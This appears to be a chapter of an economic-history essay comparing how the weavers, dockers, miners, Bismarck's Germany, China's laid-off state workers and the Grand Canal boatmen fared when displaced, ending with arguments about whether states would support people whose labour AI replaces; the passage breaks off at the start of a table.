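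Black southerners gained some public money from the vote. Cascio and Washington (2014) found that after literacy tests ended, state funds shifted towards counties with larger Black populations. Legislators may have been willing to send money to local governments, for schools and other services, while still resisting cash aid to poor families. White residents in these counties could use many of those services, but they may have regarded welfare as a payment to other people.

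Black representation in state legislatures did not reliably reduce imprisonment either. After the 1990 census, federal rules led states to create 83 new majority-Black districts, most of them in the South. *The Racial Politics of Mass Incarceration* compares the affected states with others and estimates that redistricting added 122 prisoners and 20 police officers per 100,000 people. The affected states also cut AFDC benefits by about $20 less per recipient than other states, although this result is less certain. The study suggests that Black legislators, whose constituents suffered most from crime, persuaded their colleagues to act on it. If white legislators had been retaliating, they would probably have cut welfare more.

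This seems to contradict Eubank and Fresh, but the circumstances were different. Black southerners gained votes but very few offices in 1965, whereas they gained offices in 1992, when public concern about crime was near its highest. The later estimate also covers prisoners of all races, and it is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 30 to 210 extra prisoners per 100,000.

The new legislators had little choice about how to respond to crime. In the same collection of polls, 69 percent of Black respondents and 63 percent of white respondents said the best way to fight crime was to attack the social and economic problems behind it. But state governments, which control police and prisons, have much less money than Washington for jobs, housing and income support. Prison is also cheap compared with a serious attack on poverty, which has to reach most of the poor rather than only the people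 courts convict. Prisons take less than 1 percent of the federal budget and about 8 percent of state and local budgets.

Black members of Congress had access to federal money but not enough votes to direct it. In 1993 they blocked a harsh crime bill that President Clinton supported, and in 1994 they helped write a version with funds for crime prevention in poor neighbourhoods. The administration then found that it could pass a bill with moderate Republicans instead, and cut some of the prevention money to win them over. Black members voted for the final bill by 24 to 12. In a Gallup poll that September, 63 percent of Black respondents supported it.

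## Organised workers and negotiated compensation

Displaced workers have little bargaining power when employers or governments can manage without them. Organisation here means the ability to stop production or deliver votes by acting together. Workers can be numerous, or angry like the Luddites, and still lack this ability.

Suppose a machine would save an employer $10 million a year and a union can delay it for two years. The employer should be willing to pay up to $20 million for the union's consent. If the workers can't delay the machine, their consent is worth nothing to the employer, however many of them the machine ruins. Dockers on the American West Coast could delay machines, while British handloom weavers had almost no power to do so.

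### The handloom weavers' lost earnings

Allen estimates that cotton handloom weaving employed almost a quarter of a million people in Britain at its peak around 1810–20. Politicians gave larger totals, presumably because they included linen, silk and wool. One member put the number at 800,000 in an 1835 Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *Hand-loom Weavers*. Later estimates for the whole United Kingdom are nearer 400,000.

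In their best years the weavers earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. One weaver told a parliamentary committee that his weekly pay had fallen from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5 shillings and 6 pence in 1834, although he was working two hours longer each day. Flour had become cheaper, but his weekly pay bought only 81 pounds of it in 1834, compared with 281 pounds in 1797.

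In Allen's figures, a good hand weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a power loom ran at about 35 in 1803 and 100 by 1836. A factory weaver with an assistant could run two looms, so by 1836 she produced about three times as much cloth per hour as a man weaving at home. Knowable Magazine's claim that one power loom could outproduce 10 to 20 hand weavers is too high for this period.

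### Why the weavers had so little bargaining power

A strike by hand weavers could not stop the supply of cloth for long. Plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so newcomers, including many Irish migrants, kept entering the trade. The weavers also worked in their own homes, which made it hard to enforce a common price. Higher pay for hand weavers gave manufacturers another reason to buy power looms.

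The weavers did try to act together. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* describes strikes in 1808 and 1818, petitions for a minimum wage, and four days of loom-breaking in east Lancashire in April 1826. About 60,000 of the area's 150,000 people were handloom weavers, and many were close to starving. The article interprets the attacks as a plea for government help, but ministers sent troops and offered no new policy.

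Parliament had repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, so they can't explain the weavers' weakness in the 1830s. Opponents of help for the weavers pointed out in 1835 that they were free to form unions. But John Maxwell, the Scottish member of Parliament who led the weavers' campaign, said that unions in other trades refused to admit weavers for fear that they would bring down wages.

### What Parliament refused, and why

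Maxwell obtained committees of inquiry in 1834 and 1835. The second committee voted 15 to 10 to back a bill to regulate weavers' wages through local boards, but the Commons voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce it.

Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade and an MP for Manchester, accepted that the weavers were suffering but argued that the government could not set the price of labour, that every other trade would demand the same, and that the bill would raise false hopes. John Bowring, another opponent, said that a minimum wage would push capital into power looms. He described how the collapse of an official price list for silk weavers in Lyon had led to an armed rising.

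Bowring was probably right about power looms. Allen calculated that the looms available from the early 1820s would have been profitable even if hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. A minimum wage in 1835 would have widened the power looms' advantage.

This objection did not apply to a cash grant. William Gillon, who supported the bill, challenged the government to give the weavers £20 million, the amount Parliament had recently voted to compensate slave owners in the West Indies. None of the later speakers took up the idea. Shared among 400,000 weavers, £20 million would have come to £50 each, or about three and a half years' pay at 5 shillings and 6 pence a week. The slave owners had powerful friends in Parliament. The state was also taking away what the law treated as their property, and many members may have seen that as a stronger claim than lost wages.

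Few weavers could vote in parliamentary elections, but MPs did not ignore them entirely. Bowring, who had many weavers in his Scottish constituency, said he would abstain on the bill out of deference to them. He then paired with a supporter of the bill, meaning that neither man would vote, so the weavers still lost a vote.

In July 1837 Maxwell asked only for a commission to investigate, and lost by 53 votes to 45. According to Hansard, John Fielden told that debate of 230 families near Colne in Lancashire living on 13½ pence a week per person, including parish relief. Some weavers were therefore receiving poor relief but remained destitute. Later that year the government did appoint a commission, under the Poor Law reformer Nassau Senior. In 1841 it told weavers to leave the trade but proposed no public help.

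### The dockers' agreement of 1960

American dockers, known as longshoremen, still moved much cargo by hand in the 1950s. On the West Coast they belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which bargained for workers at ports from the Canadian border to San Diego, so shipowners could not avoid a strike by sending a ship to the next port. An idle ship cost them money every day.

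The union had used this power to win rules that created extra work. The rules limited the size of each load, required large gangs and made men handle some cargo twice. According to FoundSF's local history *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leader, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues thought they could resist new methods for only so long before a showdown, and they had few allies in government or the wider labour movement. They therefore decided to give up the rules while employers would still pay for it.

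The contract, published as the ILWU's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960), required employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, which would total $29 million with the $1.5 million already collected. If new methods reduced the hours of work available, the fund would guarantee registered men a minimum weekly income. It also paid for early retirement and other benefits. The fund did not cover hours lost to a slump in trade, and benefits would fall if the money ran short.

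In return, employers could introduce machines, increase many loads, stop hiring men they did not need, and end the practice of half a gang resting while the other half worked. The union kept a minimum gang size for general cargo and a ban on making individuals work at an excessive pace. It also promised to keep working during disputes. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement.

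FoundSF puts the savings to shippers and the industry at about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund was about a seventh of that, although the men also got higher wages and better pensions. Taxpayers shared the cost indirectly, because the employers insisted that their contributions be tax-deductible. Federal tax on large companies' profits was 52 percent, so the deduction could have covered about half of the contributions, as it did for ordinary wages.

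Only fully registered dockers, known as "A" men, could claim from the fund. Partly registered "B" men kept their ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but could not claim the new money, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. Casual workers and people who might have found work on the docks later could not claim it either. The agreement protected men who already had secure jobs, but much of the lost work would have gone to others.

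Cargo grew so much in the 1960s that the income guarantee was never needed. Air Freight News reports that Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that longshoremen had suffered only a temporary setback. He had helped negotiate the agreement, so he had some reason to defend it. Longshoremen still held a long strike in 1971–72, partly over who would pack the containers.

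### When the state paid: redundancy and coal

Britain's Redundancy Payments Act of 1965 gave workers a legal right to a lump sum when an employer no longer needed them. Someone with at least two years' service received between half a week's and one and a half weeks' pay for each year worked, depending on age. The maximum was £1,200. Employers paid the workers and then recovered most of the money from a public fund financed by a levy on all employers. About 250,000 people a year received payments in the late 1960s, typically around £200 each.

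Workers did not have to belong to a union to qualify, so the act counts against the idea that only organised workers get compensation. The Labour government wanted people to move from declining firms to growing ones and hoped that payments would reduce resistance. Unions had influence within the Labour Party, but the act was a general policy rather than a concession to end a particular dispute.

Coal miners received much more. In March 1984 the state-owned National Coal Board announced pit closures, and most miners went on strike for a year. Police made more than 11,000 arrests, while the government offered redundant miners £1,000 for each year of service, so a man who had started at 16 could leave at 46 with £30,000. Employment at the collieries fell from about 180,000 in 1984 to under 60,000 in 1991. The government both repressed and redistributed to the same workforce. Paying men individually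 to leave also made it harder for the union to defend the pits.

West Germany's hard-coal industry employed about 600,000 people in 1957, and its last mine closed in 2018. Miners' representatives sat on company boards, and in 2007 the union, the mining company and the governments concerned agreed on the closing date and ruled out compulsory redundancies. Underground workers who left at 50 or older received public money until they could draw a pension. Subsidies to the industry totalled well over €100 billion, but most of this kept mines producing. Imported coal, oil and gas did more than machines to end both industries, so these cases are better evidence of what organised workers could win from a state than of how states respond to technology.

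### The American retraining and trade laws of 1962

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, when many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment. The act paid for courses and gave trainees an allowance. Almost two million people enrolled over the next decade, but not all of them had been displaced by machines. Unemployment soon fell, and officials shifted much of the programme towards poor and young people who had never had a steady job.

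The economist Orley Ashenfelter compared people who began classroom training in 1964 with similar workers who did not. He estimated that training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, and by perhaps half that after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no clear decline. But trainees' earnings had dropped just before they enrolled, so some of the apparent gain may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

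The Trade Expansion Act, passed in October 1962, offered retraining and up to a year of income support to workers who lost their jobs because of tariff cuts. President Kennedy wanted authority to cut tariffs, and this promise helped him win the support of the main union federation, the AFL-CIO. But workers had to prove that a tariff cut was the main cause of rising imports and that those imports were the main cause of their job losses. Officials approved no groups of workers until 1969 and only about 50,000 people by 1975, and union leaders came to call the programme "burial insurance".

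Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, and evaluations of the later programme have produced conflicting results. A 2012 study for the Labor Department by the research company Mathematica found that, four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning less than similar workers who had lost jobs but not taken part. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators, and found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. His comparison is more convincing because chance largely decided which investigator a worker got.

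The unions had helped Kennedy pass the tariff bill, but they could not take back that help when the payments failed to arrive. The dockers could enforce their agreement because employers still needed their labour every day.

### Organisation or the cost of paying?

The dockers may have done better than the weavers simply because there were fewer of them to compensate. If the fund covered about 15,000 men, it came to less than $2,000 each, or about four months' full-time pay at the basic rate. Gillon's proposed £20 million would have cost far more relative to the weavers' pay.

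But the cost cannot explain why Parliament offered the weavers nothing, because it could have offered a smaller sum. Four months' pay for 400,000 weavers would have cost a little under £2 million, less than a tenth of what Parliament gave the slave owners. The weavers would still have needed a new living, whereas most of the dockers kept their jobs.

Growth in the industry does not by itself explain the difference either, because cotton was also booming. It accounted for 42 percent of the value of British exports in the mid-1810s, according to the MIT Stone Center. The new jobs went mainly to factory workers, many of them women and children, while new hand weavers kept joining a shrinking trade. On the docks, the union helped to control who could register, so growth in cargo benefited the men already there. There were few dockers to compensate partly because they were organised.

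The "B" men are a useful comparison because they worked in the same ports as full union members, with the same machines and the same growth in trade. Including them would have added to the cost, but they were left out mainly because they were not full union members and so had no say in the deal. The compensation of British miners is harder to explain by low cost, since they were numerous, expensive to compensate and in a declining industry.

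Organisation therefore seems to explain which workers got a special settlement better than cost does, although these few cases differ in many other ways. Cost explains more about the terms of the settlements. Shipowners accepted the 1960 agreement because it saved them several times what they paid. They also bargained as a group, so no company could undercut the others by refusing to contribute. Some cotton manufacturers had supported the weavers' wage bill because rivals who paid less were undercutting them, but they had no association strong enough to make those rivals raise wages.

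## Why undemocratic governments also paid benefits

Workers can win benefits from governments they cannot vote out. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883 under a chancellor who answered to the emperor, and around 2000 the Chinese Communist Party paid allowances to millions of people laid off by state firms. However, the lack of democracy may affect who gets the money.

A ruler who does not need a majority of votes has little to gain from helping people who are merely poor. He has more reason to pay those who could organise mass protests, or whose work and loyalty he relies on. If so, organised city workers should get benefits before farm labourers, even where the labourers are poorer.

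### Troops for the Silesian weavers

Prussia had no elected national parliament in 1844, and appointed officials largely ran the country. In Silesia, its south-eastern province, families wove cotton and linen at home for merchants. According to *State and Society in Pre-March Prussia* (1992), a weaver's family earned hardly more than 60 taler a year, while the Berlin Statistical Bureau calculated that a working-class family of five in the province needed about 93. Poor relief barely existed. Fifteen crowded villages in one district received a total of 58 taler in a year.

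Machines were only part of the cause of the Silesian weavers' revolt. Mechanised spinning and weaving had put large quantities of cotton cloth on the market, according to German History Intersections' *Carl Wilhelm Hübner, The Silesian Weavers (1846)*. But like Britain's handloom weavers, the cotton weavers who rebelled had lost earnings more than work. Deutschlandmuseum's *The Weavers’ Revolt* says they had kept their jobs because their craft was specialised, and attributes the low prices they received to a glut. The encyclopedia entry *Weavers' Revolt* adds foreign competition and population growth as causes.

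On 4 June 1844 a crowd wrecked the house of a cloth buyer known for driving hard bargains, and the next day it attacked a manufacturer's home in a neighbouring village. Troops fired into the crowd and killed 11 people. Courts then sentenced 80 defendants to a total of 203 years in prison, 90 years of confinement in a fortress and 330 lashes.

In Berlin, a group that included liberal officials founded an association for the welfare of the working classes, and the Prussian king gave it money. The interior minister objected that "hostile and malicious forces" might take it over, although its minimum fee of four taler a year, about a fifteenth of a weaver's income, would have kept most workers out. The weavers' situation did not change, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Weavers’ Misery (c. 1850)*.

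### Why Bismarck joined a ban to a benefit

By the 1870s Prussia was the largest part of a united Germany, and workers had become harder for the government to ignore. The socialists' share of the vote rose from 3.2 percent in 1871 to 9.1 percent in 1877 (Kersting 2025, *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*). Nearly all men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament. It could not dismiss the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, but he needed a majority there to pass laws. Germany was therefore only partly undemocratic, and Bismarck had reason to care about elections.

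In 1878, the German government blamed socialists, without clear evidence, for two attempts on the emperor's life and banned most activities of their party and of trade unions. Within a year it had closed more than 200 associations and 400 publications. Socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals.

The ban was meant to break up the socialists' organisation, but contemporaries soon regarded it as a failure. Bismarck added benefits meant to remove the socialists' appeal: sickness insurance became law in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889. He said in 1881 that he wanted to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". Four years later he told parliament that even the modest progress so far would not have happened if so many people had not feared the socialists.

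Germany's 1883 health insurance law covered manual workers outside agriculture. It paid for doctors and medicine, and provided at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks of illness. Farm labourers, whom it left out, may have needed sick pay more than Berlin metalworkers did, but they were less likely to vote socialist. Kersting, following earlier historians, notes that the reforms targeted the socialists' core voters rather than the working poor.

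German workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for their sickness insurance, and employers paid the rest. Employers paid for all of the accident insurance. It is therefore unclear how much money moved from owners to workers. In Lindert's figures, German social spending barely rose between 1880 and 1910, presumably because the figures leave out much of what workers and employers contributed.

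### The socialists gained votes

Kersting tested whether the sickness insurance won workers away from the socialists. About 35 percent of Prussia's manual workers already had cover through an employer, a craft or a miners' guild, so the law made little difference to them. The law's effect should have been greatest where many workers gained cover for the first time. Kersting compared changes in the socialist vote in 229 Prussian constituencies over seven elections between 1874 and 1890, allowing for the share of manual workers in each constituency.

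The insurance seems to have helped the socialists. Their vote share rose after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional 1 percent of the population that gained cover. The parties that supported Bismarck lost about 1.5 points, although this estimate is less certain.

Constituencies with many and few newly insured workers had followed similar trends before the reform, which supports the view that the reform caused the result. The size of the effect is less certain. About 5 percent of people gained cover in an average constituency, which by Kersting's estimate for 1884 would have added 3.7 percentage points to the socialist vote share. The party gained only 2.05 points between 1881 and 1884. Either it would have lost vote share without the reform or the estimate is too high. Comparing constituencies can't show which, because it misses any effect the reform had on all of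 them equally.

The insurance started only after the 1884 election, so voters that year were not reacting to benefits they had received. Kersting's explanation is that the socialists kept the credit for social reform. Their deputies had voted against the law because they wanted a broader one, but the party then quoted Bismarck's admission in its campaigns and promoted mutual sickness funds that workers ran themselves. About 800,000 people belonged to such funds in 1885, almost a fifth of all insured workers, even though employers contributed nothing to them.

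The ban did not clearly reduce the socialist vote either. The party did no worse, and perhaps better, in constituencies where the government had closed a socialist organisation. Another study that Kersting cites found that expelling socialist leaders from cities reduced the party's vote, so the effect may have depended on the type of repression. In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party. Bismarck left office that year, and the ban ended.

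Bismarck may have been better at preventing revolution than at winning elections. The Social Democratic Party became more willing to work through parliament after the reform, and in 1914 it supported Germany's entry into the First World War. The historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler takes that support as a sign that insurance had tied workers to the state. Thirty years of rising wages and legal party politics could also explain the party's support.

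None of Bismarck's insurance laws covered unemployment. Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927, when it was a democracy. A man replaced by a machine in 1890 could apply for local poor relief, but he lost his vote in Reichstag elections while he received it. Bismarck's reforms are good evidence that a partly authoritarian government would insure workers it feared, but they did little for workers displaced by technology.

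### China's laid-off state workers

Chinese state firms had promised their workers jobs for life. In September 1997 the Communist Party's leader, Jiang Zemin, called for faster reform of these firms, and managers began dismissing huge numbers of workers. The layoffs were due much more to restructuring than to new machinery. Central planning had left many firms with more staff than they needed, and the party wanted, among other things, firms that had better technology and could compete in foreign markets.

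The Chinese government counted 28.18 million people laid off from state firms between 1998 and 2003 (State Council Information Office, *China's Employment Situation and Policies*, 2004). That figure omits many who lost their jobs. Official statistics cited in Solinger's *Xiagang and the Geometry of Urban Political Patronage in China* (2007) show that about 40 million people left state employers between 1995 and 2002 and another 20 million left collectively owned ones. Firms classified many of them as on long holiday or in early retirement, so the government usually did not count them as laid off or pay them the same benefits.

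At first the party had no adequate plan for these workers. In May 1998 it called an emergency conference after protests in the streets and the discovery that some three million dismissed workers had received nothing. It then set up support in stages:

- **Re-employment centres:** each state firm with laid-off workers had to open one, which paid a living allowance for up to three years and offered training and job advice.
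- **Unemployment insurance:** workers who still had no job could draw this for up to two years if they had paid in for long enough.
- **The minimum living allowance:** city families whose income was still below a local poverty line could apply for this payment, known as *dibao*.

*China's Social Security and Its Policy* (State Council Information Office, 2004) reports that about 24 million people registered at the centres between 1998 and 2003, and that nearly 19 million of them found jobs. Yearly re-employment rates were lower, falling from 42 percent in 1999 to 30 percent in 2001, according to Xie (2003), who wrote for a government research centre. Both could be right, since a worker who found no job one year might find one the next. The official total does not show how good the jobs were or how long they lasted.

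The central government spent 73.1 billion yuan on living costs and re-employment for laid-off state workers over these six years, about 2,600 yuan for each worker it counted. This was less than four months of average urban income in 2003. Local governments, firms and insurance funds also paid part of the cost. Many workers eventually depended on *dibao*, according to *Poverty and Pacification* (2022), an interview with Solinger in Made in China Journal. At the end of 2003, *dibao* paid 22.47 million city residents an average of 58 yuan a month.

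### Needy, dangerous or useful?

Need alone cannot explain who received this money. A researcher at the labour ministry told Solinger that the government could not help everyone and so concentrated on state firms. The re-employment programme excluded workers from collectively owned firms, though many were just as poor. Rural people outnumbered city residents and had less than a third of their average income, yet only 12.57 million received a minimum allowance or similar relief in 2003. The government argued that rural families could rely on their land and relatives. Village incomes were probably also harder to check, but officials had less reason to fear a scattered rural population than crowds outside a city hall.

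Solinger believes the party acted partly out of fear but was also sincerely trying to compensate workers it had long called its allies. Officials told her repeatedly that they could not let people starve. They had an obvious reason to say this to a foreign scholar, but the allowances did prevent some hardship.

Her interviews, mostly in the city of Wuhan, also suggest that more useful workers got more help. Former activists with good connections to managers and officials got the most help in starting businesses. In return, they employed some of the other laid-off workers and served as publicised examples of success in the market. Most of the more than 100 laid-off people she interviewed were ordinary workers scraping a living on the streets. Some had an official certificate entitling them to help that never came, and others had worked for firms that ran out of money.

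Failure to pay benefits could itself cause protest. Made in China Journal describes a demonstration in the north-east where laid-off workers demanded monthly allowances of 180 yuan that they had not received, and retired workers demanded a payment that the central government had promised two years earlier. They blamed the local government. The Ministry of Public Security reportedly counted 60,000 large demonstrations across China in 1998 and more than 100,000 in 1999, though presumably not all were about lay-offs. The authorities tolerated some protests but punished organisers. After large demonstrations in Liaoyang in 2002, a court sentenced two leaders to seven and four years in prison.

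### Using the allowance to watch people

China's *dibao* allowance began as a safety net and later became partly a means of control, according to research by the political scientist Jennifer Pan, reported in the South China Morning Post article *How China’s ‘dibao’ social safety net is being used to silence dissent*. As the Communist Party became more worried about unrest, local officials began giving the allowance to "targeted populations", people the state regarded as likely to cause trouble.

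Pan calls this "repressive assistance". In her account, the allowance gives officials a reason to keep meeting the people they want to watch. The officials learn more about the recipients, who come to feel obliged to them and depend on the money. In the chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, Pan uses a national survey and news announcements about *dibao* to test whether this works. She finds that the aid may not reduce protest on average among the people it targets, but does deter some specific activities.

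The average result is hard to interpret because officials chose recipients they expected to protest. The benefits could have had some effect even if the level of protest did not change. Paying people the government feared could also leave less for others in need. USC U.S.-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor* notes that this could damage the regime's legitimacy and provoke unrest among those it refused.

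### The boatmen of the Grand Canal

An earlier Chinese government, the Qing dynasty, neglected the boatmen of the Grand Canal. It used the 1,776 km canal between Hangzhou and Beijing to carry grain taxes to the capital, and sailors, dockworkers, boatbuilders and innkeepers lived off the traffic. After floods broke the canal in 1825, the government tried sending grain by sea. Supporters argued that this was faster, cheaper and needed less labour. The boatmen's losses therefore fit the definition of technological displacement better than the lay-offs of the 1990s do, although sailing ships were not new.

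Officials who opposed the change warned of unrest, and people with an interest in the canal helped get it reopened in 1827. The government maintained it for at least two more decades but stopped after 1855, and the northern section silted up. Linqing, a trading city on the canal, had over 200,000 inhabitants in the late 1700s but under 50,000 by the early 1900s.

Cao and Chen (2021), in *Rebel on the Canal*, studied whether the canal's decline led to rebellion. They used the Qing court's official records to count new rebellions in 575 counties between 1650 and 1911, then compared changes in the 73 counties along the canal with changes elsewhere. After 1826, the number of new rebellions a year per million people rose by about 0.038 more in canal counties than elsewhere. Cao and Chen describe this as a 117 percent increase, but their baseline is the average for all counties over the whole period,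 including the violent decades after 1826.

Other comparisons support this explanation. The increase occurred only north of the Yellow River, where the canal became almost unusable, and there was no similar increase along major rivers, the coast or the official courier roads. The result also holds after excluding counties that the Taiping rebels occupied or fought in during the civil war of 1851 to 1864. Weaker policing was probably not the main reason, because the increase was no larger in canal counties that had once had more soldiers, and existing rebel groups did not attack canal counties more often. These tests of policing are indirect, however, because no yearly figures for local troops exist.

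The choice of 1826 is the weakest part of the study. The Yale historian Taisu Zhang, in a comment that Brunet reprinted in *Shuo Chen & Yiming Cao*, pointed out that the first experiment with sea transport lasted only a year, after which canal shipping returned to normal. He thought the basic link between the canal trade and stability was probably right, but asked why a one-year interruption should have had such lasting effects.

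Cao and Chen reply in the final version of their paper that merchants now knew the canal could close, and that traffic fell again in the early 1830s. Rebellions along the canal rose in the decade after 1826, fell in the next decade as traffic recovered, and rose again from the late 1840s. This fits their account, but the traffic figures are sparse. The evidence that losing the canal led to revolt is stronger than the evidence that the effect began in 1826.

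It is also less certain that the rebels were mainly displaced boatmen. Grain prices did not clearly rise after the canal declined, and rebellions did not increase more in good farming areas, which suggests that farmers were not the main group affected. Historians have traced several gangs and rebel groups to former canal workers. One boatmen's association, once approved by the government, had more than 50,000 registered members and was the main forerunner of the Green Gang, a powerful criminal organisation in twentieth-century Shanghai.

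The government mainly protected these workers by keeping the canal open. Cao and Chen mention no payments to the workers when it closed, and they did not test whether payments would have prevented revolt.

### What a state needs in order to pay

To pay displaced workers, a state has to know who they are, raise the money and have officials who can reach them. The Qing government had registered many of the Grand Canal's boatmen, but it taxed lightly for the size of the country, and the Taiping war paralysed its grain tax just as the canal was failing.

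Bismarck's government needed little new tax revenue for sickness insurance, because workers and employers paid the contributions. It could also copy funds that factories and miners' guilds had run for years. In China, firms reported their laid-off workers to the city labour bureau, which updated its computer records each month. The finance bureau then sent the firms the government's share of the workers' allowances. Firms that did not report their workers did not receive this money.

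State capacity does not fully explain which governments paid benefits. The Prussian government could have relieved at least some of the Silesian weavers but chose not to. The king once gave 30,000 taler to an association for animal shows and horse racing, as much as 500 weavers' families earned in a year. His government also had enough officials to prosecute eighty rioters and monitor a welfare association.

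The records and officials that make payment possible can also help a government control people. Prussian officials surveyed factories and their sickness funds in 1876 partly because the growth of socialism worried them. After the insurance law passed, the interior minister told local authorities to prohibit meetings that promoted the workers' own funds. A Chinese official who visits a family to check whether it still qualifies for *dibao* can also find out who lives there and whether anyone plans to petition the government.

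English overseers did not need a national police force or large bureaucracy to pay relief, because they knew their neighbours. But they also used this knowledge to identify newcomers for removal.

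## Whether states would support people whose labour AI replaces

Every government described so far needed most of its people to work, pay taxes and fight, even while machines were displacing some of them. AI that could do nearly every job would end that need. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments would then have little reason to look after the public. They take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and bad governments.

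### The argument for an intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People produce things that governments can tax and companies can sell, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.
2. Once AI does every job better and more cheaply, educating or supporting a worker brings no return. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems.
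3. AI would also replace soldiers and officials and help the state find its opponents, so people could no longer threaten those in power as easily.
4. States compete with one another. One that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind a rival that did not.
5. Public support would therefore shrink, unless good institutions controlled the new wealth or people found a way to stay economically useful.

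Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but they expect the incentives to shape society in the long run. One of their examples is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could monopolise it and dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large infantry forces, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

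Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a related process they call gradual disempowerment. According to *Position* (2026), which draws on their work to argue for a tax on AI, governments would stop needing people's support as AI outcompeted them in nearly every economic and social role, so people would slowly lose control of the state. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each employer or ministry kept choosing the cheaper system. Drago and Laine expect a human elite to stay in charge, at least for a while, whereas gradual disempowerment could eventually leave officials and owners with little control too.

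### Do governments support only the people they need?

Rich countries already support many people whose work they don't need. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* points out that nearly every developed country pays large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and that such payments could in principle continue indefinitely. English parishes supported old and disabled people from the seventeenth century, when most of them could neither work nor vote.

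But pension recipients were a minority, and the people who paid for them could expect to join them one day. The owners of a fully automated economy would not expect to. Pensions are good evidence that governments will support some people whose labour they don't need while most adults work, but weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

The first step of the argument also overstates how well governments treat people they need. Edward III held down the wages of labourers he needed, and southern planters resisted federal welfare less once they no longer needed cotton pickers. Being needed helped workers mainly when they could withhold their labour, as the dockers could. Losing their usefulness might therefore harm well-organised workers far more than coerced ones. Even so, the displaced cotton pickers relied on taxpayers elsewhere in a country that still needed most of its workers.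 Full automation would leave no group of needed workers whose taxes could support the displaced.

One reply is that welfare now rests on votes and institutions that working people won, and that these will outlast the need for their work. British social spending grew once likely recipients could vote. It is harder to judge whether such rights would survive. Epoch AI warns that democracy may eventually disappear if its economic foundations do. But economic usefulness has not reliably protected voting rights. Black men in the American South won the vote after the Civil War. Although planters still depended on their labour, most had lost the vote by about 1900 because the federal government had stopped enforcing their right to it.

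### The comparison with oil states

No democracy has yet been able to do without its people's work, so the nearest comparison is with countries whose governments get much of their revenue from oil or minerals. Oil provides about 30 percent of public revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Drago and Laine. Norway has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each citizen. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

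Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show much, as Simon Lermen objected in a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*. Congo's supposed $24 trillion of minerals is still in the ground, and war has caused much of its poverty. Norway gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, so its government has always needed people who work and pay taxes.

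Drago and Laine quote a better comparison, by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same ruler for decades afterwards. Each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the resource income.

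Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 during a left-wing insurgency. This suggests that resource income makes it possible, but not inevitable, for states to neglect their people.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with lasting differences between countries. They followed individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm to democracy began only around the 1970s,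 when many governments took control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from the government receiving the money directly. A country's existing institutions seem to matter too. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden notes that Norway had been a stable democracy, with honest and competent officials, for decades before it found oil. Established democracies would therefore probably handle AI revenue better than autocracies, though the comparison is limited because no oil boom has replaced a country's teachers, clerks and soldiers.

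Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt, which protected people in Oman, would protect them under an AI-powered autocracy. A ruler who had bought peace could later return to repression, and revolt might be hopeless against AI surveillance and armed drones.

### When repression and transfers both get cheaper

In the earlier example of a threatened elite, L is the elite's expected loss from a revolt, R is the cost of repression, and T is the cost of lasting transfers, all now measured as percentages of the elite's income. L started at 60, R at 25 and T at 15.

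Suppose AI surveillance cuts R from 25 to 5. Growth can also cut T. If the elite's income rises fivefold and people still accept the same payments, T falls from 15 to 3. If people expect to share in the growth, the payments needed to keep the peace might rise from 15 to 40 percent of the elite's original income. That is 8 percent of its new income, so T falls only to 8.

| Situation | R | T | If people can enforce promises | If they cannot |
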